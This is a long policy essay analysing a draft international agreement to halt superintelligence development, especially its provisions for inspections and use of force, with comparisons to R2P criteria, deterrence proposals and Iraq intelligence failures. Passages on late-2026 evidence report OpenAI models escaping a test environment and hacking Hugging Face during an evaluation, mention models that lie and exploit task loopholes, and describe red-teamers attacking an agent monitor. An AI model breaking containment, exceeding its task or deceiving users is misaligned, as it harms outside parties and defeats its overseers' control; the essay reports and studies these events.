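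A limit on compute alone would not stay effective for long. The compute needed for a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, in a little over four years a 10²⁴ FLOP training run would achieve what takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. Article VIII therefore restricts research into better general-purpose training methods, training spread across many sites, and the design and manufacture of AI chips. Where such research is prohibited, states may not fund, teach or publish it. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, remains legal.

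Two provisions make it easier to justify force under these limits. Under Article II, states are to assume that a developer who breaks the training limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence, so nobody has to prove a motive. The head of the agreement's technical body can also change the thresholds immediately if delay would be dangerous, so a training run could become grounds for an attack while it is under way. Such a change lasts thirty days unless the Executive Council extends it.

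### Inspections and disputes

Under Article X, any party may ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site. If the Executive Council agrees by consensus, the host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The host country and the requesting country must both approve the inspectors, and no party has to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

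The drafters took this idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its default. Under the Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Under the draft, either the United States or China can block an inspection on its own.

Under Article XI, an accused party has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to clarify the matter. If that fails, the complainant can turn to the Executive Council, which can require more monitoring, make a violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. Scher and colleagues kept the deadlines short, hoping that states would wait for a ruling before attacking.

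But they are not obliged to wait, and the Executive Council has no deadline for its own decisions. The Commission left the same gap when it asked the Security Council to respond "promptly". Five days may also be too long. At the per-chip speed the drafters assume for 16 chips, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. But the drafters set the ceiling below the level they consider dangerous, so a state that discovers a run slightly above the ceiling should usually have time to ask questions.

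### Article XII clause by clause

The draft treaty allows a party to act on "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is conducting, or "imminently intends to conduct", illegal activities aimed at developing superintelligence. It doesn't define credible evidence or name a body to assess it, so each party judges the evidence for itself.

Under the draft treaty, Protective Actions, its name for these measures, must be "necessary and proportionate". Whether an action meets this test depends almost entirely on how dangerous the attacker thinks the project is. If a project has a one in ten chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected death toll is 800 million, and nearly any strike looks proportionate. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000. Governments could easily disagree by that much, and there is no accepted method for deciding who is right.

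Force should be a **last resort**, used only after sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". This exception could apply in almost every case, because people who fear a superintelligence project will nearly always think that time is short. The first paragraph of Article XII already cites the speed of the threat as a reason for acting early.

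The draft treaty would let states sabotage AI development with cyber operations, seize chip clusters, destroy AI hardware by military force and disable the facilities that support it. The list is open-ended and does not expressly rule out attacks on researchers. Attackers would have to minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". This is looser than the existing laws of war, which forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive, whatever the mission requires. The Commission had hoped for stricter standards than those laws set.

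Under the draft treaty, states may not use Protective Actions as a pretext for taking territory or resources, changing a regime or pursuing wider military aims, and may not occupy territory permanently. This is stricter than the Commission's rule, which ruled out overthrowing a government only "as such". It may also be easier to respect than a similar limit was in Libya, because a state can at least try to destroy a data centre without trying to overthrow the government. However, such a strike might not stop a determined government.

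The attacking state must publicly explain its purpose, identify its targets, say what would make it stop and promise to stop when that happens. NATO announced its conditions for ending the bombing of Libya only after the bombing had begun. A statement at the outset would give other states commitments to hold the attacker to. However, the statement is due only "as soon as security permits", and a state that sabotages a project covertly may argue that security never permits one.

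**Termination.** The attack must end when the coalition of parties certifies that the illegal activity has ceased, when the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed its hardware, or when the attacker decides that the threat has passed. The United States and China, the two members of the Executive Council, can each veto the technical body's decisions, so either could probably block a certification that would require it to end its own attack.

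Parties to the treaty promise not to treat a "measured" Protective Action as a provocation and not to answer it with reprisals or sanctions. This means that a party has promised not to retaliate even if another state bombs its data centres. A government with a strong army would probably not keep that promise, especially if it thought the evidence was wrong.

The Executive Council reviews every Protective Action afterwards. If it finds that an attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose sanctions or use its other powers under Article XI. All its "proactive" decisions need consensus. This presumably includes such findings, so the United States and China could each block a finding against themselves. Article XII provides no compensation for a state attacked by mistake.

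### Comparison with the Commission's tests

| Test | Commission, 2001 | Draft agreement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause | Large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing, actual or apprehended | Credible evidence of illegal work aimed at superintelligence, under way or about to start |
| Right intention | Main purpose is to halt or avert human suffering | Only purpose is to prevent superintelligence; no regime change or annexation |
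| Last resort | Non-military options explored, with reasonable grounds for believing they would fail | Sanctions and similar steps first, except when time is short |
| Proportional means | Minimum necessary scale, duration and intensity | "Necessary and proportionate"; less harm to civilians where practical |
| Reasonable prospects | Reasonable chance of success, with results unlikely to be worse than those of inaction | Absent |
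| Right authority | Security Council first | Any single party; the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards |

The drafters model most of their articles on arms control treaties and do not cite the Commission, but they arrived at versions of four of its tests.

Article XII's lack of a reasonable prospects criterion is a serious omission. It does not require a state to consider whether attacking would have worse consequences than doing nothing, though one could argue that a hopeless strike is never "necessary". Because of this comparison, the Commission doubted that force against any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could be justified, and the two that lead in AI both have nuclear weapons. If the drafters are right about extinction, even a terrible war might be the lesser evil, but a state should have to make that comparison openly before it attacks.

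### An inspection needs two governments, an attack needs one

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China must both agree before anyone can inspect a suspicious site, but any party may attack the site on its own reading of the evidence. This makes an inspection harder to authorise than an attack, even though an inspection is cheaper, less dangerous and reversible.

Letting one state act alone avoids two problems with requiring the Executive Council's consent. Each superpower could veto force against its own projects, just as permanent members of the Security Council protect themselves and their allies, and a vote could take too long. Another reason, according to Scher and colleagues, is that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own security. They expect states to threaten force in any case, and argue that writing the threat down makes it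 clearer and lets the parties set limits.

None of these reasons explains why inspections should be so hard to get. Suppose the United States suspects that China has a secret training site and asks to inspect it. China refuses. It may be hiding a superintelligence project or something else, such as a military codebreaking centre. The United States now has less evidence than an inspection would have given it and more reason to suspect the worst, and Article XII leaves it free to strike.

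The draft reduces this problem at declared facilities, where monitoring is continuous. The technical body must also pass everything it learns to both superpowers, which run their own intelligence efforts. A gap remains at undeclared sites, where the evidence will be weakest. In the earlier version, eight of fifteen members could order an inspection, so no single government could block it. The draft could close most of the gap by letting either superpower demand an inspection and by requiring states to ask for one before they attack, except in a real emergency.

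Article XII would let a government judge its own case and go to war without the Security Council, which is what China feared from criteria in 2005. China would gain this right too, but would have to accept that other states could use it against China.

### Is it self-defence?

The drafters base Article XII on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and add that the scale and speed of the threat "may require pre-emptive actions". Article 51 preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs". Training an AI model, however reckless, is not an armed attack, and the developer may not intend to harm anyone.

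Many lawyers accept that a state may also strike first if an attack is imminent. The classic standard comes from Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, who wrote in 1841 that the need must be "instant, overwhelming", with no choice of means and no time to deliberate. Article XII also uses the word "imminently", but to describe the start of the work rather than an attack. A state could therefore attack a project that was about to begin, even if it might not produce anything dangerous for years. The High-level Panel considered more distant threats like this in 2004 and concluded that a state with good evidence should take it to the Security Council rather than act alone.

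Past practice gives the drafters little legal support. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, but these attacks are not lawful just because states carried them out. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The drafters also cite Chapter VII of the Charter, which gives the power to use force to the Security Council and not to individual states. In the notes to the earlier version, they admit: "We are not policymakers and we are not well-versed in international law."

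A better argument is that the law of self-defence assumes a victim who can see an attack coming and still has time to respond. If a superintelligence escaped control, defence might no longer be possible. Some lawyers already treat an attack as imminent when the victim is about to lose its last chance to prevent it. But they have in mind an enemy who has decided to attack, and extending the idea to a developer who expects to do no harm would be a large step. Any state that considered a rival's research dangerous enough could also use the extended argument.

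### States that never signed

Article XII applies to every state, "whether a Party or a non-Party". Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, however, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, so an agreement between two countries that they may bomb a third does not change the third country's rights.

A state that joins the treaty consents to force in advance, much as African Union members have accepted intervention, and this makes some difference to whether a strike on it would be lawful. But the UN Charter prevails over other treaties, and lawyers disagree about whether consent given years earlier covers an attack that the government opposes when it comes. A non-party has neither consented nor promised to refrain from reprisals. After a strike it could invoke self-defence itself, and unlike the states that attacked it, it would have suffered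 an armed attack.

Non-parties also get fewer safeguards. The 36-hour and five-day steps apply only to complaints between parties, so a state outside the agreement has no guaranteed chance to explain itself before an attack. The drafters want outsiders to be worse off and let only members own large chip clusters, which gives states a reason to join. But a government that joins for fear of being bombed has not accepted the criteria in the way the Commission hoped.

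To withdraw, a party must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its chip clusters, and it remains subject to Article XII afterwards. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions North Korea faced over its 2006 nuclear test even though it had withdrawn from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions under the UN Charter, which still bound North Korea as a member, so they are not a precedent for action by individual states.

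Taiwan is the most awkward case. It makes most of the world's AI chips, and the drafters hope it will declare itself bound by the agreement without signing. China could claim to have credible evidence that a Taiwanese plant was supplying a secret superintelligence project, and attack it. The draft forbids using such a claim as a pretext for taking territory, but China could block any finding that it had broken this rule.

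The Security Council could remove much of the legal difficulty. Its binding decisions apply to all UN members, so it could impose the training limits on every country and authorise force case by case under Chapter VII. But Britain, France and Russia would then have a veto as well.

### Deterrence without a treaty

States could also threaten each other's AI projects without any agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of Scale AI), predicts that they will. A state with sole control of superintelligence might overpower all its rivals, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everybody, so rivals would try to sabotage the project first. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence. It recommends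 that states make this deterrence more stable by explaining what would provoke them and escalating in steps. Its main example of a provocation is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer several critics, including David Abecassis, one of the four drafters of the agreement. Abecassis had objected that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it would take months or years, and that states could agree on earlier warning signs if they could see more of each other's work. Whether states would have time to react depends on which forecast is right, and a state that trusts the faster one has a reason to attack sooner.

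Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, and so may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would still slow the project down, force its owner to spend heavily on protection and reveal how determined the owner was. This is a fair defence of sabotage, but it partly concedes the point about deterrence, because those benefits come after the threat has failed.

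Critics also warned that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja attribute that danger to the race for superintelligence rather than to their proposal. They are right that states would be tempted to attack anyway, although a doctrine that makes sabotage respectable could strengthen the temptation. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence against it. This argument faces the same legal difficulty as Article XII, but they expect norms to change once governments understand the stakes.

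MIRI's researchers had examined the same idea in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) before they drafted their agreement. The paper argues that the arrangement's stability depends on how well states can see each other's projects, how easily they can sabotage them, and how long a country would need to break out secretly. Security would have to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but poor enough for rival governments to get in. Sabotage might also stop working as each side repaired the weaknesses the other had used. Even if the superpowers stopped fearing each other, they might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it.

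Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under mutual sabotage and low under an internationally agreed halt. This contrast is probably too sharp. A halt that everyone obeyed would be peaceful, but the agreement that Scher and Barnett later helped to draft relies on the threat of force if someone cheats, and they describe this deterrence in their notes on Article XII as "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), published in the same month, argues that deterrence cannot deal with superintelligence because some powerful people find the prize too attractive. It compares the agreement to the wartime alliance against Hitler, in which rivals joined to defeat a common threat. But the United States and China would be the two members most capable of building superintelligence, so each would be the other's main suspect, which was not true of the Allies.

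The agreement's main advantage over MAIM is the evidence it could produce. States would have registers of chips, inspectors in data centres, protected whistleblowers and a clear numerical limit on training runs. A government considering an attack could check its suspicions against these, and other governments could check its public statement. But if a superpower had blocked the inspection of a hidden site, the government would have little more evidence about that site than it would under MAIM.

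## What could count as just cause against an AGI project

Article XII would let a state attack an AI project for breaking a limit on AI development. The Commission's test was based on harm, so a country that never accepted the limit could fairly ask what harm the breach had done. To persuade that country, the attacking government would need a criterion to replace "large-scale loss of life" and evidence that would convince people who don't already share its fears.

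### How the harm differs from an atrocity

Governments know roughly how massacres begin. Officials arm militias, draw up lists of victims and broadcast hatred of them, as they did in Rwanda. Nobody has seen an AI system kill a population, so governments have no record of which warning signs matter or how often a suspicious project turns out badly.

The harm could also be final. Outsiders who arrive late to a genocide can still save the survivors, but if a superintelligence killed everyone, there would be nobody left to save. This is the main reason to consider acting on weaker evidence than the Commission wanted.

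The victims of an AGI catastrophe would include people in both the intervening state and the state that hosts the project. Gaddafi expected to gain from crushing Benghazi, whereas a government with a reckless AI project hopes to gain from the technology but not from a catastrophe that would kill its own citizens. It presumably allows the work because it thinks the danger is small, so good evidence might persuade it to stop without any threat. Right intention becomes harder to judge, however, because a state that fears a rival's project usually also has commercial and military reasons to want it destroyed.

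Finally, the Commission's test covered both "actual" killing and "clear evidence" of likely killing, and a case for attacking an AI project would rest almost entirely on the second. For AGI, the case would require an even longer forecast, because AI that merely matches people might harm nobody. Scher and colleagues want to stop development before AGI because AI systems that can do AI research might produce superintelligence within months or a few years. A government that attacked an AGI project would therefore have to show that the project was likely to succeed, that superintelligence would follow and that nobody could control it.

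### Five candidate triggers

| Trigger | Visible from outside? | How early? | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above a limit | Largely, because big training runs need thousands of specialised chips | Often before training starts | Use better algorithms, or spread the work over many sites |
| Dangerous capabilities in tests | Only with access to the model | During or after training | Don't run the tests, or don't publish the results |
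| Failed safety tests | Only with access to the developer's records | During or after training | Run easy tests, or none |
| Loss of containment | Yes, if the AI system reaches outsiders who notice | Late, perhaps too late | Conceal escapes that stay on the developer's own machines |
| Refusal of inspection | Yes | Whenever somebody asks | Open the declared sites and hide the others |

**Training compute** is the easiest criterion to check from a distance, but it is the weakest indicator of danger. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone can download, took four to five times as much compute as their draft's ceiling allows, and neither has caused a catastrophe. A breach would be a good reason to question a project, but not to bomb it.

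**Measured capabilities** are closer to the harm. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that with the right tools the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. A rival government could reasonably call that dangerous, whatever OpenAI intends. But OpenAI set the threshold and judged the model itself, and it treated the result as a reason to strengthen safeguards, not to abandon the model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pointed out in January 2025 that tests just before release may also come too late, since developers use models internally first.

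**Failed safety tests** come closest to what people mean by a reckless project. But a developer can avoid failing by running no tests, and few would search thoroughly for problems if a bad result might lead to an air strike. A better threshold would be missing evidence of safety, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI hopes such documents will eventually become full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear power rely on, but calls this "an aspirational north star". Until developers know how to write a convincing safety case, nearly every frontier project, including the attacker's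 own, would fail a test that required one.

**Loss of containment** is the only one of the five that involves something going wrong in the world. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four unnamed services. The models were trying to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour. These break-ins fall far short of large-scale loss of life, but breaches like them could serve as warnings if they come well before an escape that nobody can reverse, which is not guaranteed.

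**Refusal of inspection** costs nothing to observe, but its meaning is ambiguous, since the host may have other secrets to protect.

### What outsiders could see in late 2026

The fullest outside look at a frontier developer so far took place at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing to find out how much AI was speeding up AI research.

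METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the benchmark estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration, but found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

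Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact anything non-public and removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, and the redaction is arguably a safety measure, but it means the evidence other governments would most want would also most help them catch up. METR could still disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

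On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the definition. Progress must reach twice the baseline rate, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and Anthropic must think that continuing the trend would probably bring still greater acceleration. The threshold applies if the company either observes or expects the doubling, and Anthropic based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It did not publish the forecasts behind that expectation.

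The company admitted in its filing of 2 November that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. In August it had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two, and METR later calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the same report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not. So even people with an agreed definition and access to the private figures could not say for certain whether a project had crossed a line, and foreign intelligence analysts would have much less information to judge from.

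The threshold is also a weak model for an international trigger. It is part of a policy that Anthropic calls "a voluntary framework" and can rewrite. An earlier version of the policy included a commitment to pause development, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. When the threshold is met, the current policy calls for closer monitoring, security research and reports. Anthropic addresses the policy's more demanding recommendations to the whole industry and declines to commit to following them alone. If other states treated Anthropic's November statement as grounds for coercion, companies would learn to stop making such statements.

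OpenAI's September pause is even harder to check. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs with no live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The pause shows that a developer may stop voluntarily, which matters for the last-resort criterion. But outsiders must rely on the company's account for nearly all of this, and it appeared almost seven weeks after the pause ended.

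Better evidence may become available. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announces that METR and three other research organisations will examine its models and monitoring on site. Earlier in the year, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

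All of this access is by invitation, and a government running a secret project would invite nobody.

### How large the risk is

The case for a large risk starts from how developers make AI models. A model's behaviour comes from a training process that adjusts up to trillions of numbers, and engineers can't set the model's goals by hand or read them from those numbers. Scher and colleagues argue that developers have failed at easier versions of this problem, since current models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks. They expect the hardest problems to appear only when AI systems are too powerful for people to recover from a mistake.

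They also cite people outside their own institute. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, put the chance of catastrophe at 20% in 2023, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said 10 to 25%. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, assuming AI that outperforms people at every task, while most gave less than 10%.

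In a 2024 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against basing policy on estimates of the probability of existential risk from AI. They argued that there are three ways to justify such an estimate, and that none works here. Forecasters have no past cases to count, and nobody has a physical model of AI that yields a probability, as models of asteroid impacts do. The third way is personal judgement, which they think should carry no weight in policy when forecasters have no record of success with comparable events.

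*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity. It predicts that the largest effects will take decades, because organisations adopt new methods slowly, and argues that people can keep control through familiar measures such as monitoring, restricted access and audits. It warns that trying to keep AI in a few hands could make society more fragile by concentrating power and leaving fewer people able to build defences. It favours measures that make sense under a wide range of forecasts. A strike on a data centre does not meet that standard, because if the essay is right, the strike would start a war over an ordinary industry.

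The evidence from 2026 supports parts of both positions. METR's estimate weakens any reassurance based on slow technical progress, but it concerns benchmark tasks, while Narayanan and Kapoor's argument rests mostly on how slowly people put AI to use. The July breach showed that isolating a model is not enough to contain it, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports. Yet OpenAI responded as engineers in other industries do, by stopping, investigating and adding safeguards. Neither side has evidence that settles what would happen with a far more capable AI system.

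### When a tiny probability seems to be enough

If the feared loss is extinction, nearly any strike can look proportionate under Article XII, even when the probability of extinction is tiny. Suppose a strike would certainly stop a project but kill 1,000 people. Counting only expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today, the strike is worthwhile if the project has more than a 1 in 8 million chance of killing everyone. If the strike also has a 1% chance of starting a war that kills 100 million, its expected death toll rises to about a million, but the threshold is still only about 1 in 8,000.

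Nobody can tell a 1 in 8,000 risk from a 1 in 8 million risk when the event has never happened. A government that wanted to attack could therefore always claim a probability above the break-even point, so the test would not restrain it. Opponents could use the same arithmetic to rule out the attack, since they can always imagine an equally small chance that the strike leads to extinction, for instance through nuclear war.

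A usable test therefore needs a minimum probability, below which force is ruled out however large the imagined loss. The Commission's word "likely" suggests more than half. The estimates above from Bengio and Amodei both fall short of that, so a threshold that high would rule out force even if they were right. One in ten is a possible compromise, though any figure is partly arbitrary. The threshold should apply to the risk from a particular project, because a general estimate for AI covers every developer over many years and is of little use in judging one training run.

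### False alarms

Even with a floor, false alarms remain a problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one project in 20 is dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of dangerous projects but wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, 50 are dangerous and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 harmless projects, so only about a third of the 140 flagged projects are dangerous.

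A one-third chance of catastrophe is well above a minimum of one in ten, and it would certainly justify an inspection. But a state that bombed every flagged project would hit about two harmless ones for each dangerous one. If a second, equally accurate test made errors unrelated to the first's, it would confirm about 40 of the 45 dangerous projects and about 10 of the 95 harmless ones. Roughly 81% of the projects flagged by both tests would then be dangerous, which would satisfy even the Commission's "likely" standard. However, requiring both tests to flag a project would miss 9 or 10 of the 50 dangerous projects, while the first test alone missed 5.

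If the host refuses the second test, the refusal is also evidence of danger, though weaker than a positive test result. Suppose 80% of flagged dangerous projects would refuse an inspection, and so would 40% of flagged harmless ones, because they have other secrets. Then 36 dangerous and 38 harmless projects would refuse, and a refusal would raise the chance that a flagged project is dangerous from about a third to just under half.

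These results depend heavily on the assumed share of projects that are dangerous. If only one project in 200 is dangerous, about 96% of the projects flagged by the first test are false positives. Nobody knows the true share, and there are too few frontier projects to estimate it or the test's error rates from experience.

### Iraq's missing weapons

American intelligence agencies faced the same problem when they assessed Iraq's weapons. In October 2002 they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, more than a thousand people searched the country and found no stockpiles. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

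Much of the evidence used to justify invading Iraq in 2003 has a counterpart in AI. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for uranium centrifuges. Specialists at the US Department of Energy correctly judged that the tubes were better suited to artillery rockets. AI chips are at least as ambiguous, because the same cluster can train a new model or run an old one. An Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, described mobile laboratories for biological weapons. American analysts relied heavily on his account although their own agencies had not questioned him about it, and he later admitted that he had made it up. The account of a defector from a secret AI laboratory could be just as hard to check. Several countries' agencies reached similar conclusions about Iraq, but they shared some of their sources, so their agreement was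 weaker evidence than it seemed.

The agencies were also wary of underestimating Iraq, because inspectors had discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that its nuclear programme was much further along than expected. So when Iraq shut inspectors out from 1998 to 2002, analysts suspected that it was hiding weapons again. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and that Saddam had left the matter unclear partly to deter Iran.

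Inspectors did better than the intelligence agencies. They returned to Iraq in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, said he needed months more. The governments that wanted war went ahead with the invasion less than two weeks later, even though the inspectors had checked at least the nuclear claim and reached the right answer.

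### A possible wording

One replacement for the Commission's phrase would be "a chance of at least one in ten that a particular project will cause death on a mass scale". The evidence would have to come from at least two independent sources. The host government would also need to have refused an inspection, or let the work continue after inspectors confirmed the danger. Under this standard, breaching a compute limit would justify an inspection, but no single trigger would justify force.

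The government should also have to publish its doubts. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people who make high-stakes decisions about AI record what they do not understand and whether it matters. The paper tries this method on the argument that superintelligence would kill everyone, and finds that people have to rely heavily on theory when direct measurements are missing, although the theory still has to be tied to evidence. A public record of doubts would have been useful in 2002, when the published version of the American assessment of Iraq left out many of the caveats in the classified one.

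The floor would require a government that honestly put the chance of extinction at 8% to refrain from force, even though the expected toll would be 640 million deaths. MIRI's researchers could reasonably call that reckless. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody can honestly produce such a percentage, and if they are right, no government could meet the test until the evidence about AI improved greatly.

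## Who could act against an American or Chinese project, and by what means

Even if a government had evidence that met this standard, the project it wanted to stop would most likely be in the United States or China, where companies do most frontier AI development. Both countries have a Security Council veto and nuclear weapons, so an attack on either would fail the tests of right authority and reasonable prospects.

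A veto is a smaller obstacle than the threat of nuclear retaliation. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syria in 2018 even though Russia protected Assad in the Council, and no larger war followed. Nobody could count on avoiding a larger war after bombing a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia. The Commission reached much the same view of the five permanent members in paragraph 4.42. A recommendation from the General Assembly could get round the veto but would not remove the threat of retaliation.

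The host government can order a company to stop and, if the company refuses, send in the police and cut off the electricity. R2P begins with a state's duty to its own population, and for AI this is the most practical part of the doctrine. Outside pressure matters when the American or Chinese government refuses to act or runs the project itself.

### Consent, weaker targets and milder measures

The United States and China could agree to pause together. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but let everyone else continue, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. A joint pause would therefore give more time than an American one, but it would not last unless other countries joined.

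Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow monitored each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Barnett, who helped draft MIRI's agreement, doubts that today's leaders would accept anything similar unless they came to see it as the only way to avoid a race to catastrophe.

With such an agreement, each government could restrain its own companies under its own laws, and most coercion would be unnecessary. Cheating would be harder to deal with. In arms control, the other side can respond to it by building more weapons. That threat is weak here, because a government that thinks superintelligence would kill everyone makes its own position worse by building one. Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce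 the rules on others. This is plausible when the cheat is a small country, but less convincing between nuclear powers, whose leaders can be very worried about both AI and nuclear war.

Alternatively, states could apply the criteria only to weaker countries, where a strike might have a reasonable prospect of success. The Commission answered the obvious charge of unfairness by saying that being unable to rescue everyone is no reason to rescue nobody, but this argument works much less well for AI. Stopping a massacre in a small country saves its victims whatever happens elsewhere. Destroying that country's AI project would not protect its people from a superintelligence that escaped from a laboratory in California.

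Such a strike might reduce the total risk very little. Suppose, hypothetically, that an American and a Chinese project each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a project in a smaller country has a 1% chance. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 19.8%, and destroying the third project reduces it to 19%. If the two powers had already stopped, all the remaining risk would come from the third project. They would then have a much stronger case for acting against it, and a better answer to the charge of double standards, because they would be enforcing a rule they obeyed themselves.

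A third possibility is to write criteria for measures short of force, for which the Commission accepted a lower threshold. States can take many of these measures without a Security Council vote, and most are unlikely to start a war.

### From inspections to air strikes

| Measure | How fast it works | Against the United States or China | Against a weaker state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection demand | Days, if the host agrees | Easy to justify, but either can refuse | Easy to justify, and harder to refuse |
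| Chip export controls | A year or more | Need no Council vote; right intention is doubtful | Could pass the tests if the exporters restrain themselves too |
| Sanctions | Months to years | Council sanctions face a veto; national ones invite retaliation | Could pass the tests, with or without a Council vote |
| Cyber operations | Months to prepare, then sudden | Doubtful on right authority and reasonable prospects | Doubtful on right authority; better prospects |
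| Air strikes | Hours, once forces are in place | Fail on right authority and reasonable prospects | Need Council approval and a target that is hard to rebuild |

Reasonable suspicion is enough to request an inspection, because an inspection harms nobody. If the host country refuses, outsiders can still learn something from satellite images, electricity use and chip sales records, which Barnett suggests as partial substitutes. As a smaller first step, the United States and China could tell each other where their large data centres are.

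Export controls are also fairly easy to justify legally, because a state can generally decide what its companies sell abroad. A small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers, so a few governments could cut off most of the world. But controls don't disable the chips a country already has, and smugglers can bring in more that appear in no official records.

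Better algorithms also weaken the effect of chip controls. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold to sixtyfold a year. If controls leave a country with a quarter of the chips it would otherwise have had, algorithmic progress makes up for the loss in about fifteen months at the slower rate and about four months at the faster one. The country would still be less advanced than it would have been without controls, but they would delay it from reaching any particular level of danger by only about four to fifteen months.

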